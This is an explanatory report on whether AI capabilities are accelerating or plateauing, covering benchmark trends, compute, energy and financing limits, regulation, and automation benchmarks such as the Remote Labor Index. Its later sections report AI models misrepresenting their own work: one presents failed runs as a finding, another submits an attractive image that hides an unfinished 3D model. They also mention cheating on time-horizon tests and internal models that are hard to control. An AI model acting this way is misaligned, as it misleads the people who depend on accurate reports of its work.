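Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures. One, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The others are an index built from mathematics tests, METR's time horizon, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

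To combine tests of different difficulty in the mathematics index, Epoch AI modelled the chance that a model answers a question correctly as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It estimated all the values together, so a model gets more credit for an answer that most others got wrong.

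Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve only to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the following six months. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time.

On three of the four measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. A pair of straight lines described the data best overall, with one line for models trained to reason at length and one for models without such training. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best, possibly because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. But a change would also have been hard to detect, because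 there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up all depend heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are less independent than they seem. A pair of straight lines describes a single lasting increase in pace rather than progress that keeps getting faster. Several continuously accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish which pattern is correct.

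Progress at individual labs suggests that the pace increased only once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents helping with the research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started training reasoning models at scale later than OpenAI did. If so, the same method sped up each lab once, and there is less reason to expect another speed-up from AI's help with research.

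By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record ECI score of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described this as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. As a rough comparison, scores rose 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (about 17 a year) and 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 (about 19 a year). Epoch AI changed its calculations in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so a difference this small may mean nothing, though a sharp slowdown would still have been visible.

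Nobody knows whether a point on the index always stands for the same amount of improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts AI measures with a thermometer, on which every degree is the same size. No measure of AI capability has that property, so both "progress is accelerating" and "progress is hitting a wall" can be effects of the scale. The objection is serious for small changes in slope, but it matters less for the claim that models have stopped improving, which researchers can test by checking whether new models do things that old ones couldn't.

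### Prediction error at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 models after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. The slower fall in the earlier period fits Sutskever's 2024 remark that gains from pretraining had plateaued, but if there was a plateau, it ended within about two years.

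Whether the faster pace will last is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the pace should slow once it has finished. The errors also come from predicting text in OpenAI's own codebase, so they may not represent other subjects.

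Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes a similar curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He notes that prediction error after pretraining leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The ECI, which is based on tests of finished models, shows no comparable break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use longer answers, so lower prediction error need not bring an equal gain on tests.

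### The mathematical results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of the difficulties with scales and test sets, because a proof is either right or wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). By July the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

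Larger results followed in the autumn. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, as Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Two weeks later an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent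 to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

A batch of results that OpenAI posted in October gives a better idea of how often the models fail than a list of successes can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. A day after posting the batch, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error. The batch also weakens Marcus's objection that the Riemann proof relied on human guidance, because a single prompt leaves little room for such guidance.

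These results rule out a ceiling at 2025 levels in mathematics, though they are weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

### Consistency, judgement and everyday work

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), instead tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built them from questions that some model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

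Random errors could produce a drop of this size without any deep inconsistency. A model that was right 97% of the time would then get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. Either way, someone would still have to check simple tasks for occasional mistakes. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The exam measured reliability at one point in time, so it can't show whether reliability is improving more slowly than before. Narayanan's tests, in which reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, are better evidence of slow progress.

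Judgement also lagged in METR's November tests. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Some evidence from everyday work also points to slower growth. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's data implied, widening the gap Naam had found between the two. This is probably the best evidence that measured progress is slowing where it matters for jobs. But it covers one company over four months, and staff may hand over messier work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

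### What the measurements rule out

The OECD's stalling scenario has already failed. It put the software horizon at four hours in 2030, but even the lower limits for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are higher, at 5.3 and 5 hours. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure counts every detected cheat as a failure.

The OECD's slowing scenario is harder to test this early. Starting from about two hours in August 2025, a horizon that doubled every seven months would have reached about 9 hours by November 2026. If the second doubling took 30% longer than the first, it would have reached about 7 hours. METR's intervals are far too wide to distinguish the two. The reported horizon of a working week is well above both, so progress on software tasks has so far been faster than in either case.

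None of this rules out a plateau that begins in 2027, and researchers might take some time to notice one because measurements of time horizons are so uncertain. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. If horizons normally double every four months, progress would have to stop completely for about nine months before the best model's horizon fell to even a fifth of what the trend predicts.

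## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing

AI has improved while developers have used far more computing power every year. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. To keep this up, developers need more chips, electricity, training data and money, and a shortage of any one could slow progress even if the methods still worked. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with others that Hobbs and colleagues collected for the OECD.

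| Input | Recent growth | Estimated limit | When it could start to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | Factory output, and the share of it that leading labs can get | About 2029 or 2030 |
| Electricity | Power for the largest training runs grows 2.2-fold a year | Supply for a single run of roughly 4 to 16 gigawatts | About 2030 |
| Training data | 2.6-fold a year | About 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text | 2026 to 2032 |
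| Investment | 70% a year | The largest companies' own cash flow, which grows 23% a year | 2026 |

### Chips, electricity and data

The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

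Leading labs can grow faster than chip production for as long as they take a rising share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of the total after five years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it by about mid-2029 and could then grow no faster than the total.

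Better hardware design somewhat eases the limits on computing growth, mainly for running models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which often limit how fast a model can generate text.

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, expect the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity. Hobbs and colleagues use a figure of about 6. They put all the data centres in the United States at about 20 gigawatts and the whole country's average use at 477. If the largest run's demand kept growing 2.2-fold a year from 6 gigawatts, it would match the country's current use in less than six years.

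Developers can get round local shortages by splitting a training run between several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. The energy efficiency of AI hardware also improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Water is less likely to be a lasting limit, because new data centres can reuse their cooling water. Construction takes longer to speed up. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started on most of the large ones they will use in 2028.

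The limit on data is the least certain of the three. The Longterm Wiki cites Epoch AI's estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text between 2026 and 2032. Hobbs and colleagues still expect training sets to keep growing until 2030, because developers can add video, audio and model-generated data. Generated data works best where a computer can check it, so a shortage of human text would probably slow AI progress on open-ended work more than on mathematics or programming.

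Together, the estimates that Hobbs and colleagues cite imply that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. They warn that nobody has tried anything on this scale and that it would need funding.

### Why money could run short first

Companies can relieve a shortage of chips or electricity by paying for new factories and power stations, but they have no similar way round a shortage of money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and The Information quotes an estimate of up to $50 billion from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. A 6-gigawatt training run would therefore need facilities worth about $230 billion to $300 billion.

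Chips improve too slowly for computing power to grow this fast without more spending. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen 49% a year, so a developer that wants to buy four times as much new computing power each year as the year before has to spend about 2.7 times as much (4/1.49). Epoch AI estimates that the world's spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of the United States' GDP. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027 and shows how much spending would rise at different growth rates.

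| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in new computing power | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2029 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 4-fold | $2.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 70%, the recent trend | 2.5-fold | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| None | 1.5-fold | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

In the first row, the bill for 2030 is more than half the size of today's American economy. Even on the recent trend, it would reach about 15% of that economy. Epoch AI concludes that computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would add chips every year, and the new chips would be better.

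Most of the largest companies have already reached one financial limit, because they are investing more than their businesses bring in. In 2026 Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in buildings and equipment, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for 2025 in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In the third quarter, free cash flow, the money left after investment, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta but not at Microsoft.

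In June, Epoch AI projected from current growth rates that investment would overtake cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. Both companies reached that point sooner. Reuters' *Alphabet's cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time on record. Meta's turned negative a quarter later. Cash flow varies with the season, so one bad quarter doesn't establish that the trend has changed.

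All four companies are profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. Even when their cash flow is negative, they can keep building by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. But a company that pays for its data centres this way has to keep persuading investors that the centres will earn the money back.

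### Whether revenue will pay for it

Anthropic's accounts give reasons for both optimism and pessimism about whether spending on AI can keep growing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, the latter mostly because of an accounting charge. It has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the next year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of expected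 computing costs.

Anthropic can afford this if its revenue keeps growing fast. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, faster than Anthropic's spending on computing power, which Epoch AI finds has been growing fourfold a year. If growth fell to 20% a quarter, revenue would only double in a year, and the company would have to cut its plans or find much more outside money.

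Outside money has been easy to find so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, lenders put up $34.5 billion for a separate company to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom, which profits from the sale, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which lenders provided without Broadcom's support, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic then sold about $81 billion of shares in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

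Cloud companies also have large backlogs of orders. CFi.CN's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal, puts the four companies' total customer commitments at about $2.3 trillion. It says analysts expect their combined free cash flow to fall from $180 billion in 2025 to minus $186 billion in 2028, then rise well above its previous peak once all the data centres are in use.

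However, some of that backlog probably consists of promises of future spending by AI labs. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. If the labs' customers don't pay enough, the labs can't keep those promises, and the cloud companies' orders shrink. The guarantees carry a similar risk. Google has agreed to cover part of the rent on Anthropic's data centres if the company that leases them stops paying, but Google's parent, Alphabet, is spending more cash than it brings in.

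As a rough calculation, if spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year, AI would eventually have to bring in at least that much each year just to replace worn-out and outdated equipment. Anthropic's revenue alone would reach that rate in less than two years if it kept growing at 47% a quarter, but would take nearly four years at 20%. No company has earned that much from AI, and competition may force prices down in the meantime.

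People who expect investment to retreat think lenders and shareholders will lose patience first. A slowdown in revenue would increase the labs' need for outside money and make investors less willing to provide it. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a downturn among these companies could spread through the whole economy, and that their borrowing could raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

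An immediate fall in investment looks unlikely, because in 2026 Anthropic's revenue is still growing faster than its computing costs and lenders are still lending. Fourfold growth in computing power seems much harder to sustain until 2030. A fall in investment would take time to affect AI because construction is slow. If investors pulled back in 2027, many projects already under way would probably still open in 2028.

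### How far slower growth would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen to METR's time horizons if computing power grew more slowly. In their model, a horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power too. A slowdown therefore holds back both, and the growth of horizons turns out to be proportional to the growth of computing power:

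future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past computing growth) × future computing growth

These are logarithmic growth rates, so a drop from fourfold to twofold a year counts as a halving. In the OpenAI data they used, horizons and computing power had grown at nearly the same rate, so the ratio in brackets is about 1. Horizons would then double every 6 months if computing power grew fourfold a year, every 9 months if it grew 2.5-fold, and every 21 months at the 1.5-fold rate that flat spending would eventually bring.

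Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's forecasts, in which its spending growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the old trend implied. The 80% horizon is delayed more because it starts shorter, so more of its growth has to come after the slowdown begins.

Progress in 2026 has probably made the first of these dates too late. Models reportedly reached a 50% horizon of a working week in November, so they need only about two more doublings to reach a month of work, or 167 hours. At five months per doubling, they would get there in autumn 2027, before OpenAI's forecast slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 would then mainly delay when models can handle longer projects and reach the higher success rates that unsupervised work needs, so human reliability might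 stay valuable for years longer.

The proportional rule rests on limited evidence. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept the algorithms the same but varied the amount of training. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of computing power, horizons rose about as the rule predicts, though they levelled off slightly among the largest models.

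The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit the discovery of better algorithms, so it excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own research enough to make up for scarcer chips. Hobbs and colleagues found conflicting evidence on this point. One analysis suggests the most important new algorithms help only when models are very large, which would make progress depend heavily on computing power. Another finds that limits on computing power would be unlikely to slow the discovery of algorithms dramatically. If the second is right, the delays would be shorter than the model predicts.

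### Slowing down by choice

Progress could also slow if people choose to slow it. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found these stronger models hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

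The US government has already delayed some releases. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

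Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

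A deliberate slowdown could look like a technical plateau to anyone who can test only public models, but a lab that withheld a model could still use it for research. When the restriction ended, customers might get several generations of improvement at once, leaving workers less time to adjust than if the same progress had arrived gradually. Restrictions can also end quickly, whereas a technical plateau would last until somebody found a better method. Anthropic's withdrawn models were back on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order.

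The effect also depends on what the restriction covers. A ban on release would stop other firms from using a model while the lab's own capabilities kept growing. A limit on training or on capability growth, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, would slow both the lab's progress and other firms' access to better models. Labs in other countries could use the time to catch up, though they might lack the chips to do it quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

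Financial commitments make it harder for a lab to withhold its best model for long. The lab gives up the revenue the model would bring but still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Unless investors covered the difference, it would have to cut its spending or release the model.

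## Whether AI can do whole jobs

A job is a bundle of tasks, so AI can be good at many of them and still be unable to replace the person who does them all. Since 2013, studies based on lists of tasks have estimated that machines could do about half of American jobs or tasks. But AI scored very low on tests of complete pieces of paid work until 2026, when its scores began to rise quickly.

### How researchers score exposure

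Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into about 19,000 tasks. Researchers rate each task for whether AI could do it or speed it up, then average the ratings within each occupation. GovAI's *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* explains that AI experts can judge each task description directly or write a rubric that sorts tasks by traits, such as whether they are physical or routine. Some studies also use a language model as a rater. These methods are cheap and cover most of the economy, but they don't require anyone to check whether a machine can actually do the task.

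The best-known early estimate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. In 2013 they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and nine O\*NET traits, such as how much an occupation needs dexterity, originality or persuasion, then used it to estimate the chance that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a chance above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs, and Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do those jobs within a decade or two.

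Ten years later, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls. Many readers had taken the 47% as a forecast of unemployment, but Frey and Osborne had estimated only what machines could technically do. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues, writing for the OECD, looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing. They put only 9% of American jobs at high risk, because most people in "automatable" occupations also did things that machines couldn't. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations also looks wrong now. Their model gave writers, mathematicians and developers of software applications only a 4% or 5% chance of automation, but programming and mathematics are now what AI does best.

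In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used a less demanding test, counting a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needed to do it without lowering the quality. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. About 15% of American workers' tasks met the standard with a language model alone, and 47% to 56% did with extra software built around the model. The resemblance to Frey and Osborne's 2013 figure is a coincidence, since theirs was the share of jobs that machines might take over entirely, not the share of tasks that people might do faster.

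Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, based his ratings on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. His index ranks management, science and engineering as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Frey and Osborne had put most managers, scientists and engineers among the safest. An exposure ranking therefore depends heavily on what its authors expect to be hard to automate.

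Newer measures use records of what people do with AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by the O\*NET task they resemble, and by whether the user hands the task over or works through it with the model. It has data on 7 of the 30 tasks listed for librarians. These records are better evidence than a rater's guess, because somebody has at least tried to use AI for the task. But they come from one company's product, so they miss a librarian who uses ChatGPT, and they can count a student's search for sources as a librarian's task.

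In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, reported by 7.1% of respondents. Losing one task need not end a colleague's job, but it may mean that a contractor loses the client.

### What 80% exposure can mean

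Suppose an insurer employs five claims handlers, who each spend four hours a week on each of ten tasks. AI can do or speed up eight of the tasks, so the job's exposure is 80%.

| What AI does with the eight tasks | What the insurer does | Hours of human work a week | Claims handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts each from four hours to three, including checking | Handles 25% more claims | 200 | 5 |
| Cuts each from four hours to three, including checking | Handles the same number | 160 | 4 |
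| Does them alone | Leaves the other two tasks with the handlers | 40 | 1 |
| Does them alone | Gives the other two tasks to managers | 40 | 0 |

The exposure score is the same in every row. The first two rows also have the same technology, and one handler in five loses their job only because the insurer doesn't find more work. In the last row, the occupation disappears even though AI can't do a fifth of its tasks. This can happen when the remaining tasks need little specialist knowledge, or when they existed only to support the eight tasks AI can do, such as drawing up a rota for the team that did them.

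Exposure scores also rely on a list of tasks, and such lists are hard to get right. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it, and asked readers to report any tasks it had missed or misdescribed. Work that falls between the listed tasks, such as noticing that two teams have made incompatible assumptions, may not get a score.

### From single tasks to finished work

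A more direct method is to have people who know the work judge what AI produces. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 3,000 tasks derived from O\*NET. AI succeeded on about half of them in 2024 and about 65% in 2025. Success meant at least 7 on a nine-point scale, which Fortune (2026) explains as work that someone could use without editing. The chance of a 9, or "superior" work, never rose above 50%. Fortune concludes that AI is more likely to fail than succeed where a job needs creativity or precision. But many people keep their jobs without doing superior work half the time, so a score of 7 is probably the fairer standard.

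AI models can do well on single tasks but very poorly on complete projects. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many professions, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The most expensive cost over $10,000, and all 240 together cost $143,991.

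An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judge each project as a whole, because in early trials a design could satisfy a detailed checklist and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but because nearly all projects fail, this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

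| Date | Best model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 passes out of 218 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that American export controls interrupted the test at that point. If the model had failed the other 22 of the 240 projects, it would still have scored 14.6%. Its later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators apparently finished the test once the model was available again, and it passed three of the remaining projects.

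Some of the rise by July came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The paper reports that this improved results, but not how much of the gain came from the reviewer. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. Claude Opus 4.8 had a reviewer too and scored 8.3%, so the reviewer can't explain Fable 5's lead, though the larger budget might explain part of it.

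If all 240 projects had used the full $150 limit, the cost per successful project would have been about $950, since only 38 passed. The professionals charged roughly $600 on average. The true cost was lower because most runs stayed under the limit, but a client would also have had to work out which 38 projects were good.

AI could not yet do that checking. The researchers built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D file and look around to notice the difference.

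The November result comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. These scores are comparable with July's only if people judged the work again, which they probably did. If an AI judge as lenient as July's had scored the work, Fable 5.1 would really have passed only 6% to 8% of projects, about half as many as the older Fable 5.

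Even a very high score on the index would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every brief contains all the information needed. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but consider its tasks too self-contained to show that a profession can be fully automated. But the index has much more design, video and audio work than most tests of AI, so it may understate what models can do in jobs that are mostly writing and programming.

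A client may also benefit from work that fails the test. If a designer can make a rejected draft acceptable in two hours, and starting from nothing would take eleven, the client needs nine fewer hours of the designer's time. The automation rate still counts that project as a complete failure.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which depends more on knowing how one organisation does things. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks, and AI failed all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its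 own workspace, about as much context as a new employee gets, and one attempt, with no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that models may have met the easier requirements first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation. None of the six models Hong tested in November met the standard for an employee either, although one of them, Fable 5.2, passed 41% of freelance projects that month.

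Several of the failures were in areas where people are supposed to have an advantage over AI. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still crammed too much into its own, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart. New employees are expected to learn a house style on the job from examples like these. GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgement in a pilot experiment. It limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The faked bathroom picture was a failure of reliability, and it was worse than an ordinary mistake because it hid that the work was unfinished.

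Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI's researchers removed that task from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work. That success rate was probably high enough because a person can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right. It would be too low for a long analysis that takes a day to check.

These tests provide little evidence about physical skill, social trust or legal responsibility. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest models "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs.

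### Why scores can lag and then jump

A client may reject a whole project because one part is wrong, so AI's success rates on the separate steps have to be multiplied together, as in Kremer's O-ring model. The table shows the chance of getting all 20 steps of a project right if AI is equally reliable on each and its mistakes are independent.

| Reliability on each step | Chance that all 20 are right |
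|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If a project has 20 steps and all of them must be right, an AI that improved from 70% to 80% reliability on each step would still fail almost every project. A smaller improvement, from 90% to 98%, would take it from failing most projects to completing most of them. The same arithmetic suggests why a reviewing agent helps. If it corrected half of the mistakes made at 95% reliability, the chance of a fully correct project would rise from 36% to 60%.

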